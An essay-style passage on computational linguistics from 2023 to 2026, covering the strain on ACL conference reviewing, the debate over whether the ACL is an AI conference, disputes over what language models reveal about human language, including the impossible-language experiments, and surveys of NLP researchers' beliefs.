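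Journalists also began seeking out researchers. Bender counted only five working days without media contact between January and June 2023, and Callison-Burch testified to Congress. Dugan was flattered when reporters asked him where the technology was heading, and although he had no idea, he "would answer confidently". Ellie Pavlick thinks researchers began choosing paper titles to attract journalists or Silicon Valley enthusiasts. An "NLP expert" quoted in a newspaper in 2023 might have studied language models for anywhere from two to twenty years.

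Some researchers found that negative results had become unwelcome. In late 2023 Choi showed that the latest GPT models, which seemed good at multiplication, became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. People who did no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly, and she says their reaction was "almost as if I'd hurt their baby". She moved on to other problems because she didn't want to be known only as a naysayer. Models have since improved greatly at arithmetic.

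### Seventeen thousand papers

By 2022 the ACL's venues had about 25 times as many authors as in 1980. Growth since then is clearest in the number of papers. The ACL's 2026 meeting received 12,148 submissions and accepted 2,296 for the main conference and another 2,163 for *Findings*, a companion publication (ACL, 2026).

The ACL's conferences share one reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which works in cycles. On June 20, 2026 its editors apologised to authors for not warning them sooner that they would have to review more papers, in ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). Their figures, at three reviews per paper, give:

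| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 |
| Area chairs, who weigh the reviews | 1,415 | 1,424 |
| Reviews needed per reviewer | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Papers per area chair | 7.4 | 12.0 |

The editors called this a "luxury problem", since most of the papers were honest work. To cope, they had also lowered the qualifications for reviewers. The ACL's executive has since approved a policy meant to make reviewing sustainable. It applies to submissions from October 2026 (ACL Rolling Review, 2026).

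Ehud Reiter (2026), in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences?*, notes that the same cycle in 2025 had about 8,000 submissions and suspects that much of the increase comes from people who need a certain number of papers to get a job or a degree. There is some evidence that authors were careless, since the ACL rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026 after finding references to works that don't exist. Reiter, who acknowledges that he co-edits one of the ACL's journals, wants lighter reviewing at conferences and more serious work in journals.

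### "ACL Is Not an AI Conference"

With so many newcomers and so much money in the field, ACL members began to argue about its purpose. Bender (2024) discussed this in her presidential address, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference*, in Bangkok on August 14, 2024. According to her slides, researchers in computational linguistics and NLP ask how languages differ, how to build tools for tasks such as transcription and translation, and how to tell whether the tools work. The slides said that people in AI ask how to build machines that think like humans or surpass them. Bender said that by "AI" she did not mean machine learning. She also said that AI requires language processing, but that language processing is more than a step towards AI.

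She argued that trying to prove a machine intelligent distorts research by encouraging people to misuse benchmarks, demand comparisons with closed models, and collect so much training text that none is left for a fair test. She also said that reviewers dismissed papers that used no LLM, studied a single language in detail, or made only modest claims. She listed eight papers at the conference that she considered unrelated to AI, including one on speech recognition for Mvskoke, a Native American language.

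Yoav Goldberg replied the same day in *ACL is not an AI Conference (?)* (Goldberg, 2024). He agreed with her title and with most of her advice on good research. But he called her definition of AI a straw man because it was based on the beliefs of billionaires and people who expect an all-powerful machine. By that definition, he wrote, the leading academic AI conferences would not be AI conferences either. He also thought she had drawn the limits of language too narrowly, because people reason in words, so a researcher who studies how a model reasons may well be studying language.

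Goldberg wrote that the ACL, despite its name, is an NLP conference and not a computational linguistics one. He meant computational linguistics in the narrow sense, the study of language itself, and thought such work belonged at a separate conference where its authors would find readers.

David Mortensen, a computational linguist at Carnegie Mellon University, disagreed with both Bender and Goldberg in ChangeLing Lab's *Is ACL an AI (or NLP or CL) Conference?*. He wrote that Goldberg was ignoring the many people like himself who do computational linguistics within the ACL. He thought computational linguistics, NLP and machine learning all belonged there. He considered "AI" a marketing term that has been applied to everything from hand-written grammars, including the kind Bender is known for, to neural networks. He proposed keeping the initials and changing the name to the Association for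 Computing and Language. Mortensen supposed that Bender wanted to keep out machine learning, but she expressly denied this in her slides. Even if "AI" is only a marketing term, she could still be right that the marketing affects which papers people write.

Bender and Goldberg disagree less about closed models than they seem to. Goldberg says that authors should compare their work with the best closed systems when their claim depends on it, and that reviewers should not demand the comparison when it is irrelevant. Friedrich describes a paper from her own group that offered a new way to create training data for a difficult task and clearly improved medium-sized models. Reviewers rejected it mainly because GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored about 61% on the task and the group's model scored 57%. The paper's contribution was the method, so the comparison was irrelevant under Goldberg's rule. The rule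 is sound, but these reviewers ignored it, and Bender was complaining about reviewers who do that.

Other evidence supports her complaint. In *I am worried by NLP research culture*, Reiter (2026) reports that senior reviewers have recommended rejecting papers purely because they used no neural model, and that some marked such papers as outside the ACL's scope. Mortensen once received a very low review score because his methods were well known, even though he had used them to answer a question about particular languages. An area chair with a broader view intervened. Mortensen thinks it is unhelpful to say that AI enthusiasts are pushing linguistics out.

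### Resnik's "success catastrophe"

On July 5, 2026, Philip Resnik opened the ACL's meeting in San Diego with a keynote on the field's relationship to AI. In a summary published by Language Log, he says that computational linguistics, a term he uses broadly to include NLP as its engineering branch, is suffering a "success catastrophe" because the commercial success of LLMs has upset three balances. He argues that researchers have neglected what earlier generations learned in favour of new methods. They treat language mainly as a way to get information in and out of AI systems, and pay little attention to what is distinctive about it. They also care more about preparing young members for jobs in industry than about adding to human knowledge.

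Resnik doesn't want the ACL to give up LLMs, but he fears it will become one more machine learning conference if it works on nothing else. He also thinks the field can no longer correct itself. Earlier swings between rules and statistics happened because people could pursue an unfashionable method until it worked. Now a few companies hold most of the power, and the dominant method needs enormous resources.

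Mark Liberman, who published the summary, answered that a community which looks marginal now may lead the next period, as he and Church had argued in 2021. History gives him some support, since neural networks were marginal until about 2011. But word2vec needed less than a day of training to beat its rivals, and nobody can challenge today's chatbots on their own tests with so little training. A new method might still win recognition for explaining something about language, or for working in a language with little text. Reviewers would have to value those things, which was the subject of Resnik's complaint.

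Nissim reached similar conclusions before hearing the keynote. Her paper, *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026), uses Italian to show what can go wrong when nobody attends to the language. Only about 0.11% of the training text of Meta's Llama 2 was Italian. To make "Italian" versions of Llama models, researchers trained them further on instructions that GPT-3.5 had translated from English, then tested them largely on translated benchmarks. One English question asks what your hallux is, and the right answer is "big toe". The Italian word for both is *alluce*, so the translated question contains its own answer.

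A hospital in Milan may not care whether its chatbot learned Italian from Italians, as long as patients get good advice. But a test with questions like that can't show whether they will. Nissim suggests that researchers separate heavily adjusted tools that aren't meant to sound human from smaller models trained on unaltered text for studying language. She says she isn't fully convinced by this idea, and she helped build one of the models she criticises.

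### Territory and merits

Two ideas from sociology fit parts of this dispute. Thomas Gieryn used "boundary-work" to mean describing science in ways that set it apart from other activities, which scientists usually do to protect their authority, money or independence. Andrew Abbott used "jurisdiction" to mean a profession's recognised claim to deal with a certain kind of problem, and argued that professions compete for jurisdiction.

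Bender's paired lists are a clear case of boundary-work, since she puts careful habits on her field's side and hype on the other. Goldberg does something similar when he says computational linguistics belongs at another conference and concludes that activism leads to bad science. Mortensen wants a wider boundary, but he also leaves "AI" outside it. Each of them describes an ACL where their own kind of work belongs.

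A change in who could claim authority over machines and language helps to explain the timing. Before 2020, anyone who wanted to know about the subject would have asked computational linguists. Bowman says that the people in companies who did the early work on scaling had never been close to academic NLP, which saw them as outsiders. When their systems began doing the field's tasks, these people could also claim to explain how the systems worked. Their claim was strong because they had built the systems and often knew what was in the training data.

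Such interests affected people on every side. Tal Linzen remarks that it is hard to have a scientific conversation when some participants have a stake in a company that may be worth $50 billion. He works part-time for Google himself. According to his ACL (2026) biography, Resnik advises Trustible, which sells AI governance technology, so he benefits a little when businesses worry about AI's risks. Bender has written a book against AI hype, and the University of Washington's *Videos, Slides, Posters and Blogs* lists her 2025 lecture for UNESCO on why education need not accept AI as inevitable. It would be hard for her to change her mind in public. People whose research LLMs replaced also have a reason to find fault with LLMs, though disclosure forms don't cover it.

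But researchers did more than defend their territory. Callison-Burch was impressed by the technology that had overtaken years of his students' work. Potts set out to expose GPT-3 and reported that he couldn't. Goldberg, who rarely agrees with Bender, accepted the title of her paper, and Nissim included her own model among her bad examples.

The arguments can also be right or wrong regardless of motive. If a company hides its training text, outsiders can't rule out that a model has seen the test, even if the critics who point this out have their own reasons to resent the company. Goldberg is right that researchers who ignore the strongest systems will draw false conclusions about what is possible, however convenient that view may be for people who work with such systems. Sociology explains more about whether the ACL is an AI conference, because that depends largely on what its members decide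 to make it.

The ACL could check Bender's complaint about reviewers by comparing, over several years of submissions, how often it accepts papers of similar quality with and without LLMs. Similar quality would be hard to judge, and papers without LLMs are becoming scarce. According to a keynote cited in richiem's *ACL 2025 Reflections*, 67% of that year's papers had "LLM" in the title or abstract. Still, a rough count would be better evidence than the individual cases that Bender's supporters and critics have offered so far.

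## The dispute over what language models tell linguists, 2023 to 2026

While the ACL's members debated their society's purpose, linguists argued about whether language models could teach them anything about people. The dispute became public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. Computational linguists ran many of the experiments that both sides cited.

### Chomsky and Piantadosi

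In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in The New York Times, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that programs like ChatGPT are built on a mistaken idea of language. A child can work out a grammar from very little evidence, they argued, because humans have an innate universal grammar that limits which languages they can learn. They said ChatGPT has no such limits, so it would learn a humanly impossible language as easily as English. They concluded that a system that can learn anything can't explain why human languages take the forms they do.

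Their example was "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They wrote that a program might well take the sentence to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. The models of the time interpreted it correctly. The claim about impossible languages had somewhat more evidence. The essay linked to a 2020 study in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that recurrent networks learned verb agreement easily even when part of each sentence was reversed.

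The psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who had argued with Felix Hill that text can teach a model much about meaning, posted the opposite verdict online in 2023. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, points out that developers built none of the principles that generative linguists had called necessary into these models, which learned grammar anyway. He also holds that a trained model is itself a theory of language. His comparison is a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared, and who writes one formula to cover both:

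$$F(r, \alpha) = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \frac{1}{r^2}$$

At distance 2, the first term alone gives a force of 0.5 and the second alone gives 0.25. If the physicist measures 0.25, the best value of α is 0, so fitting α is a way of choosing between two theories. Piantadosi says that training a language model is also a way of choosing between theories, but from a vastly larger set.

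The comparison is partly right, but the physicist can interpret the result because she wrote down both candidates and knows what α means. Nobody can read a theory of relative clauses off billions of parameters, and Piantadosi agrees that finding out what they mean takes further scientific work. The model has also been fitted to text, so it may be an excellent theory of what people write but a poor theory of how a child learns to speak.

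People on both sides often confuse the claim that models use language well with the claim that they explain how humans do it. A pocket calculator adds correctly, but that doesn't explain how a seven-year-old adds. Piantadosi had strong evidence that models use language well. When he asked ChatGPT how an ant could sink an aircraft carrier, it produced a coherent story whose opening words appeared nowhere on the web. His argument against innate grammar requires more than good use but less than a full explanation of how humans use language. If any system can learn grammar without a certain built-in principle, then learning grammar doesn't require that principle. Children might still have it, though, and the system in question was trained on at least a few thousand times as much language as a child hears. Piantadosi concedes this gap, but he cites research suggesting that 10 to 100 million words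 are enough for most syntax, and predicts that models will learn from child-sized amounts of text with small changes to their design.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, answered that how children manage with so little is the central mystery of language learning. Roni Katzir, a generative linguist, gave ChatGPT a longer version of this pair of sentences to show how far it was from a child:

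- The person that Mary met and that John will talk about arrived.
- The person that Mary met and that John will talk about his new idea arrived.

In English, if one of two joined clauses leaves a gap for "the person", the other must too. ChatGPT preferred a sentence that breaks this rule, and called it clearer and more informative. Katzir added that a bigger model getting this right would change nothing, because the question is what a learner concludes from roughly the language a child hears. That standard is reasonable, but it makes the chatbots in the dispute irrelevant whether they succeed or fail, leaving only small models trained on modest amounts of text as possible evidence.

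Katzir's other argument concerned what languages have in common. No known language has a word "gleeb" such that "Gleeb boys smoke" means that there are more boys than smokers. The idea is easy to grasp, since "boys outnumber smokers" expresses it. Katzir sees no reason why a learner without built-in preferences would avoid such words, so he infers that people have them.

### Impossible languages

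Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. They took a collection of English text meant to be closer in size to what a child encounters and rewrote every sentence by a rule that no human language follows. The real rules work on tokens, but whole words show the idea:

| Language | Rule | "He cleans his messy old desk" becomes |
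|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | A new random order for every sentence | old his He desk cleans messy |
| Fixed shuffle | One scrambled order for all sentences of the same length | messy He desk his cleans old |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering within each group of three | his He cleans desk messy old |
| Even-odd | Every other word first, then the rest | He his old cleans messy desk |
| Partial reversal | Everything after a marker R runs backwards | He cleans R desk old messy his |
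| Hop | The verb's ending, S, comes four words late | He clean his messy old desk S |

For each language they trained GPT-2 small from scratch five times with different random starting points. They measured its perplexity on new sentences as training went on:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})}$$

If the model gave every word in a text a probability of 1/50, its perplexity would be 50, as though it were always choosing among 50 equally likely words. When the model learns a language well, it reaches a low perplexity early in training.

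Compared with the shuffled languages, English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, which got closer to English as the groups got smaller. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, a version of English with the marker added. The differences were minimal for the hop languages, so Kallini and colleagues looked at the verb endings separately. The model was better at predicting an ending right after the verb than one four words later. They then swapped internal values between sentences with singular and plural subjects. The networks tracked the subject's number in much the same way in all the hop languages, but learned to do so sooner when the ending was in its natural place. They suspect that GPT-2 is biased towards languages in which words that help to predict each other are close together,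 as they tend to be in human languages.

The random shuffle in this result is weak evidence about what GPT-2 learns easily. Six different words can be put in 720 orders, and if the order is random, no learner can predict it. That alone roughly triples the perplexity of a six-word sentence. The fixed shuffle is better evidence, because someone who knew the rule could undo it and predict the sentence as well as in English.

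Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that GPT-2's failures on some impossible languages prove nothing about whether it learns as humans do, because every learning method must do badly on something. They say the random shuffle has no structure to learn, and that the fixed shuffle is really a separate scrambled language for each sentence length, which any learner would find harder than one language. GPT-2 learned several of the other impossible languages almost as easily as English, and they argue that even one such success shows that the model doesn't learn as humans do.

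Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the original experiment, replied that Bowers and Mitchell had misdescribed it, since every impossible language was harder than English. Both accounts fit the same graphs, because a language can be harder than English and still almost as easy to learn. Futrell and Mahowald's better argument is that if humans can learn some impossible rules, learning them can't disqualify a model. In a 2003 experiment, adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real one. Generative linguists cite the same experiment for their own side, because Broca's area, a brain region involved in language, responded differently to the impossible rules. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether "impossible" means that people can't learn a rule or that they learn it by other means. The two sides haven't agreed on this, and researchers can't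 settle it by raising children on an impossible language.

The experiment has not held up well beyond English. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated it with nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and six kinds of alteration. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). Local shuffling made eight of the nine languages harder, but in seven of the nine the real language was no easier for GPT-2 than its complete reversal. Difficulty also varied much more between languages than between real and altered versions. Russian and Italian were harder for the model than every impossible version of the other seven languages. Xiulin Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?* (2025), also found that how well models learn languages does not separate real ones as a group from impossible ones.

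Ziv and colleagues split text into tokens differently from Kallini's group and used other training settings, and they admit that these differences could have affected the results. Their GPT-2 learned fully reversed English more easily than normal English, the opposite of what Kallini's group found, so the choice of language can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. They argue that a method for discovering human-like preferences should give the same results under reasonable changes in training. That seems right, and it weakens the 2024 result, though it doesn't show which set-up is more like a person. Neither group tested a model larger than GPT-2.

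Kallini and Christopher Potts propose using such failures to improve the models. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), they suggest changing a network's design step by step, for example by limiting how well it can connect distant words, until it separates possible languages from impossible ones. The network's behaviour might then help to classify languages whose status is in doubt. This risks circularity, because a network that researchers have adjusted to match their list of possible and impossible languages may simply extend the assumptions behind that list. To show that it does more than this, the network would have to predict something the researchers hadn't used to adjust it, such as which invented rules adults find hard.

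### Twenty-five commentaries

In 2026 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, along with 25 commentaries by other researchers. The two linguists reject both Chomsky's dismissal of language models and Piantadosi's claim that the models refute Chomsky. They think language models can't replace theories of grammar but can serve as "model systems", somewhat as laboratory animals do in medicine.

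Their main argument is about learning. A straight line and a wild curve can pass through the same five points, so a learner needs a preference, called an inductive bias, to choose between them. Universal grammar is usually a strict version of this, in which the wild curves are not available to the child. Large neural networks can represent the wild curves and have enough parameters to memorise their training data, yet they usually learn something simple that also works for new data. Adding still more parameters often helps. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that innate limits on grammar remain possible but learning doesn't logically require them, and that whatever is innate may be a set of soft preferences.

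They also draw an analogy with vision. AlexNet, a network built in 2012 to classify photographs, developed edge detectors like those biologists had found in animals' brains in 1959. Networks of this design, when trained to recognise objects, also matched later stages of visual processing in primates. The argument is that hard problems may have few good solutions, so systems that solve them may come to resemble one another. They acknowledge that the evidence for language is less clear.

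Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call LLMs "useless for linguistics". LLMs assign probabilities to strings of words, they write, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. Futrell and Mahowald think many objections share this form, which they call the String Statistics Strawman:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from structured representations.
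2. Language models, like n-gram models, are statistical models trained on strings of words.
3. Chomsky established in 1957 that the statistics of strings are not enough to characterise language in the sense of step 1.
4. Therefore language models do not model language in that sense.

Step 4 does not follow, even if the three premises are true. Step 2 describes what a model learns from, and step 3 describes what a model can represent if it only keeps counts of strings. But a system can learn from strings and represent something else. Children learn from sounds, as Futrell and Mahowald point out, and nobody concludes that they know only sounds. A grammar of rewriting rules with probabilities attached gives every string a probability, as a language model does, and also builds a tree for it. These examples show only that a language model could contain grammatical structure. Experiments like those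 on subject-verb agreement are needed to find out whether a particular model does.

Some of Bolhuis and colleagues' objections don't depend on the strawman. They note that children go through stages in which they use structures absent from the adult speech around them, and that LLMs show nothing similar. An account of how children learn has to explain these stages, even if a chatbot can be fluent without them. Their objection about energy use is weaker. They compare the brain's 20 watts with the 70 megawatts that one company needed for its computers in Memphis, but linguists mostly work with small models, and Futrell and Mahowald put the electricity for training one at about 36 cents.

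Lupyan, a psychologist, thinks the critics are applying the wrong test. He argues that people use language to do things, such as coordinating with others or persuading them, and that a system that can do this has learned language whether or not it fits a theory of syntax. If it doesn't fit, he writes, "so much the worse for minimalist syntax", Chomsky's current theory. He compares the critics to people who see bears keep a fire going all winter and insist that it can't be real fire. In an informal experiment, he asked people and GPT-5 to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible. Other participants rated the two sets as equally meaningless and couldn't tell which sentences GPT-5 had written.

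Lupyan makes a strong case that models use language well, and by 2026 it would be odd to deny it. He also asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are all too credulous to recognise mere parroting. But people can tell that a chatbot writes well without knowing how it does so, and its success doesn't make it a model of the human mind or show how humans came to use language.

### Resnik and Marr's levels

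Philip Resnik made that objection in detail in *Are Language Models Models?* (2026). The paper uses the vision scientist David Marr's scheme, in which an information-processing system can be explained at three levels. For a system that adds up a bill, the computational level covers what it works out, the total of the prices, and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents the numbers and which steps it follows, such as adding the units and carrying the tens. The implementational level covers what physically carries out the steps, whether neurons, gears or transistors.

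Resnik finds that language models do poorly at all three levels as models of people. They do poorly at the implementational level because their designers gave up resemblance to the brain long ago. At the algorithmic level, the argument from vision assumes that systems solving the same hard problem will end up with similar methods, but sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by using echoes. Computer programs can also reach the same answer in different ways. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. A program that stores the last two numbers gets to the thirtieth in about thirty steps, while one that applies the definition afresh each time needs more than a million. No one could tell from the output alone which program produced it, though they might from the timing.

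Resnik adds that medical researchers use mice to study tumours and ferrets to study influenza because they already know which mechanisms these animals share with humans. Nobody has comparable knowledge about language models. He imagines two aliens who read everything ever written, become wonderful conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains, and he sees no reason to expect those brains to contain human mechanisms.

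He accepts that, at the computational level, a network may approximate many facts about language, but somebody would still have to connect the approximation to steps a brain could carry out in real time. He is happy to use language models as tools, for instance to estimate how predictable each word is and therefore how hard a sentence will be to read.

Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from a shark they could dissect, including which of their assumptions about hunting were wrong. They also think that people process sound, grammar and meaning together, whereas Resnik says language breaks down into distinct subproblems, which makes the comparison with vision doubtful. Their reply gives a good reason to study the models, but it doesn't answer the point about mice and ferrets. A shark is useful to dolphin scientists even if it hunts quite differently,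 so "model system" is a misleading name for it. Resnik's word, "tool", probably understates its value, because a tool doesn't usually suggest new hypotheses.

Other commentaries objected to the evidence itself. Ármannsson and colleagues, in *Linguistics should not stop worrying about languages other than English* (2026), point to the models' shortcomings in Icelandic. Futrell and Mahowald accept that researchers have relied too much on English, but reply that one language is enough to show that a general-purpose learner can acquire a human language, and that it would be astonishing if English were the only one. Their argument supports that claim but not the broader one that models share the preferences behind human languages generally, which Ziv and colleagues' results across nine languages weakened most.

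### Prior theories and changed minds

Most of the researchers reached verdicts that match what they already believed. Bolhuis had written with Chomsky about language as a system inside the mind, and anyone who defines language that way has little reason to study a program trained on text. Piantadosi already thought that meaning lies largely in the relations between concepts. Futrell studies how efficient communication shapes language, and he finds in language models a preference that his own work had proposed for people. Some researchers are also interpreting experiments that they or their collaborators ran. Bowers and Mitchell defend the conclusion that Chomsky drew from their 2020 study. Futrell, Mahowald and Potts defend the 2024 study, which they disclose they co-wrote. Katzir has published with all three researchers behind the nine-language test. This doesn't make any of them wrong,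 but a count of experts for and against would mostly show how many belong to each school of thought.

Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, argues that evidence can't settle the dispute because the camps disagree about what counts as evidence, such as whether a preference between two sentences shows knowledge of grammar. Hao also asks why Piantadosi declared victory in 2023, when OpenAI had already shown with GPT-2 in 2019 that its models could write, and credits commercial success. That is probably part of the reason, but ChatGPT also wrote far better than GPT-2. Researchers on both sides also accept some of the same tests. In the dispute over impossible languages, nobody dismissed the learning curves as meaningless, and the nine-language study used a method from the researchers it contradicted.

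Evidence has changed some minds on narrower questions. Goldberg's 2019 results with BERT went against his own group's 2016 conclusion about agreement. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2025), the generative linguist Chesi grants part of Piantadosi's case. He accepts that there is evidence against the claim that children hear too little to learn grammar without innate help, and he criticises his own school's idea of simplicity. He still wants generative linguistics to recover a central place in the study of language.

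## What surveys of researchers show, and how well predictions have held up

Only a small minority of the people who work on language models publish arguments about them. To learn what the rest thought, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Julian Michael had written the long reply to the octopus paper two years earlier. The survey asked researchers to agree or disagree with 32 disputed statements, with no neutral option, and to guess what share of their colleagues would agree.

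### An even split in 2022

The team reported answers only from people who had published at least two papers in ACL venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 of them (5%) answered. Of those, 58% were in the United States.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
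| Text-only tests can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| The field should make more use of neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

Researchers knew that they were evenly divided over whether language models understand language. But they thought nearly half their colleagues believed in scaling, when only about one in six did. This was the largest such error in the survey, and it probably means that believers were more visible than their numbers would suggest. The people who were completely sure of their guesses had the largest average error.

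Linguistics had more support than people expected. Half the respondents thought some important problems would need explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax trees, and 61% expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw on specific results from linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues found the 61% figure surprising because the most-cited systems of 2022 hardly drew on such results.

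The statement about understanding concerns only "some" model with enough data and computing power, so a person could agree with it and still think GPT-3 understood nothing. Respondents also used their own definitions of "understand", although only 3–5% rejected any given question in this group as ill-posed. Agreement rose to 67% when the statement allowed a model to learn from images and other data as well as text.

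Although the overall split was even, answers differed widely by region and gender. In the United States, 61% agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Men were more likely to agree than women, by 58% to 37%. Women were more likely to think that linguistic structure would be necessary, by 65% to 42%.

The difference by region matters because Americans were 58% of the respondents but only about 35% of the ACL's members. If *x* is the rate of agreement outside the United States, then

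$$0.58 \times 61 + 0.42 \times x = 51$$

which makes *x* about 37%. With Americans at 35% of the total, overall agreement would be 0.35 × 61 + 0.65 × 37, or about 45%. Even this is a rough correction, because members aren't quite the same group as recent authors, and researchers in Asia and the Pacific were 26% of the members but only 8% of the respondents. Nobody knows what most of them thought.

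Respondents' answers on different subjects were loosely related. Those who thought a text-only model could understand language were less likely to think linguistic structure necessary, and more likely to see recent work as progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The correlations were −0.38 and +0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Many researchers therefore held combinations of views that fit neither the enthusiasts' camp nor the sceptics'.

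### Somewhere between ants and amoebas

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a broader group about the word "intelligence". Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 researchers from fields including NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy completed the survey. About 29% agreed that current systems based on LLMs are intelligent. When respondents picked the intelligent entries from a list of animals and machines, more of them picked ants than chatbots, and more picked chatbots than amoebas.

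| Group | Did not call current systems intelligent |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 71% |
| Computational linguistics | 86% |
| Artificial intelligence | 73% |
| Cognitive science | about 55% |
| Senior researchers | 77% |
| Postdoctoral researchers | about 52% |
| Students | about 44% |

Answers also varied with research goals. About 16% of respondents said they were trying to create intelligent technology, and they were more likely than others to call current systems intelligent. People who study how technology affects society were more likely to disagree strongly that current systems are intelligent. The survey can't show whether the goals or the opinions came first, because someone impressed by chatbots may well decide to build them.

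The 86% that makes computational linguists look especially sceptical is uncertain, partly because some of the groups were very small. Researchers in human-computer interaction were the only group in which a majority called the systems intelligent, and there were eight of them. If there were 30 computational linguists and 26 said no, the true share saying no in the field could plausibly lie anywhere between about 70% and 95%, even if those 30 were a random sample.

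The survey went out through mailing lists and social media, so the respondents weren't a random sample. Another 86 people started it without finishing, and many of them stopped after the background questions, when those about intelligence began. Those who continued probably cared more than most about the word "intelligence", and most of them worked at universities in north-western Europe or North America.

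The 86% also describes only people who chose the label "computational linguistics" for themselves, not the whole community around the ACL. "Natural language processing" was a separate answer, so someone who builds translation systems could have picked either. "Linguistics" wasn't on the list, so a linguist who never works with computer models might have chosen "computational linguistics" as the closest option.

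Højer and colleagues see a change since the even split of 2022, because only 36% of their respondents listed language understanding among the things that current systems lack. But the 2022 respondents had to agree or disagree that a text-only model could ever understand language, while the later respondents ticked items on a list of what systems such as ChatGPT lack. Someone might leave a box empty because they thought chatbots have the ability, because they weren't sure, or because they thought the word didn't apply. On the same list, 47% didn't tick "embodiment", meaning that a system is situated in a physical environment, although ChatGPT has no body. The respondents also differed, since the 2022 results cover only authors in the ACL's venues. Measuring a trend would require asking similar people the same question twice.

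More recent surveys of experts are mostly about what AI will be able to do and when. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a monthly panel of 339 experts. Its forecasts can be checked against later events, unlike most opinions about intelligence.

### Statements that time can settle

Some of the 2022 statements were forecasts too. One can be checked in 2030 by looking for ideas from linguistics in the five most-cited systems. By 2032 it will be clear whether funding and jobs in NLP have fallen by at least half from their peak, as 30% of the respondents expected. The statement about scaling is harder to judge. Developers have scaled up a great deal since 2022, but they have also begun training models on problems with checkable answers, and people could disagree about whether that was an "existing technique" in 2022.

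The statement about understanding isn't a prediction, because two researchers could agree on every answer a model will give over the next ten years and still disagree about whether it understands language. Their disagreement would be about what the word requires, or about something inside the model that doesn't affect its answers. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how researchers talk to journalists, explains why outsiders miss this. It seems reasonable that a person has to understand something to predict it, so readers assume that a model that predicts well must understand too, but researchers disagree about whether it must.

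The two kinds of claim often appear in one sentence. *NLP Meets the World* cites a 2025 paper on "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The paper argued that because these models' accuracy collapsed on complex tasks, they cannot think. Anyone can repeat the measurement on the next model. If that model solves the tasks, the measurement no longer supports the conclusion, but someone could still believe for other reasons that these models cannot think.

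A forecast needs a task, a date and a result that would count against it. The claim that a chatbot doesn't understand the patient becomes useful to a hospital when it comes with a prediction, for example that the chatbot will miss more emergencies when patients describe their symptoms vaguely.

### Failures that were supposed to last

Several critics of neural networks made specific predictions, usually naming a task that such a system should fail because of the kind of system it was. Linzen and colleagues chose verb agreement in 2016, Bender and Koller chose simple arithmetic in 2020, and Chomsky and colleagues chose interpreting the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" in 2023. Language models passed each of the first two tests within two years of its proposal, and could already pass the third when it was proposed.

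These cases are well known because the critics were wrong, so they don't show how often critics are wrong in general. Each critic had a theory of what the system lacked and inferred from it that the system would fail, without considering that it might get the right answer another way. Linzen and colleagues had at least tested networks before drawing their conclusion.

Yejin Choi tested the GPT models of 2023 on multiplication and found that they did badly. Her finding was true of those models, and would have been mistaken only as a prediction about later ones.

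Critics can answer that people write about famous failures and developers train new models on that writing, so a corrected answer shows only that the model was trained on discussion of the failure. This is a fair objection to many individual examples, such as GPT-3's advice about the bear.

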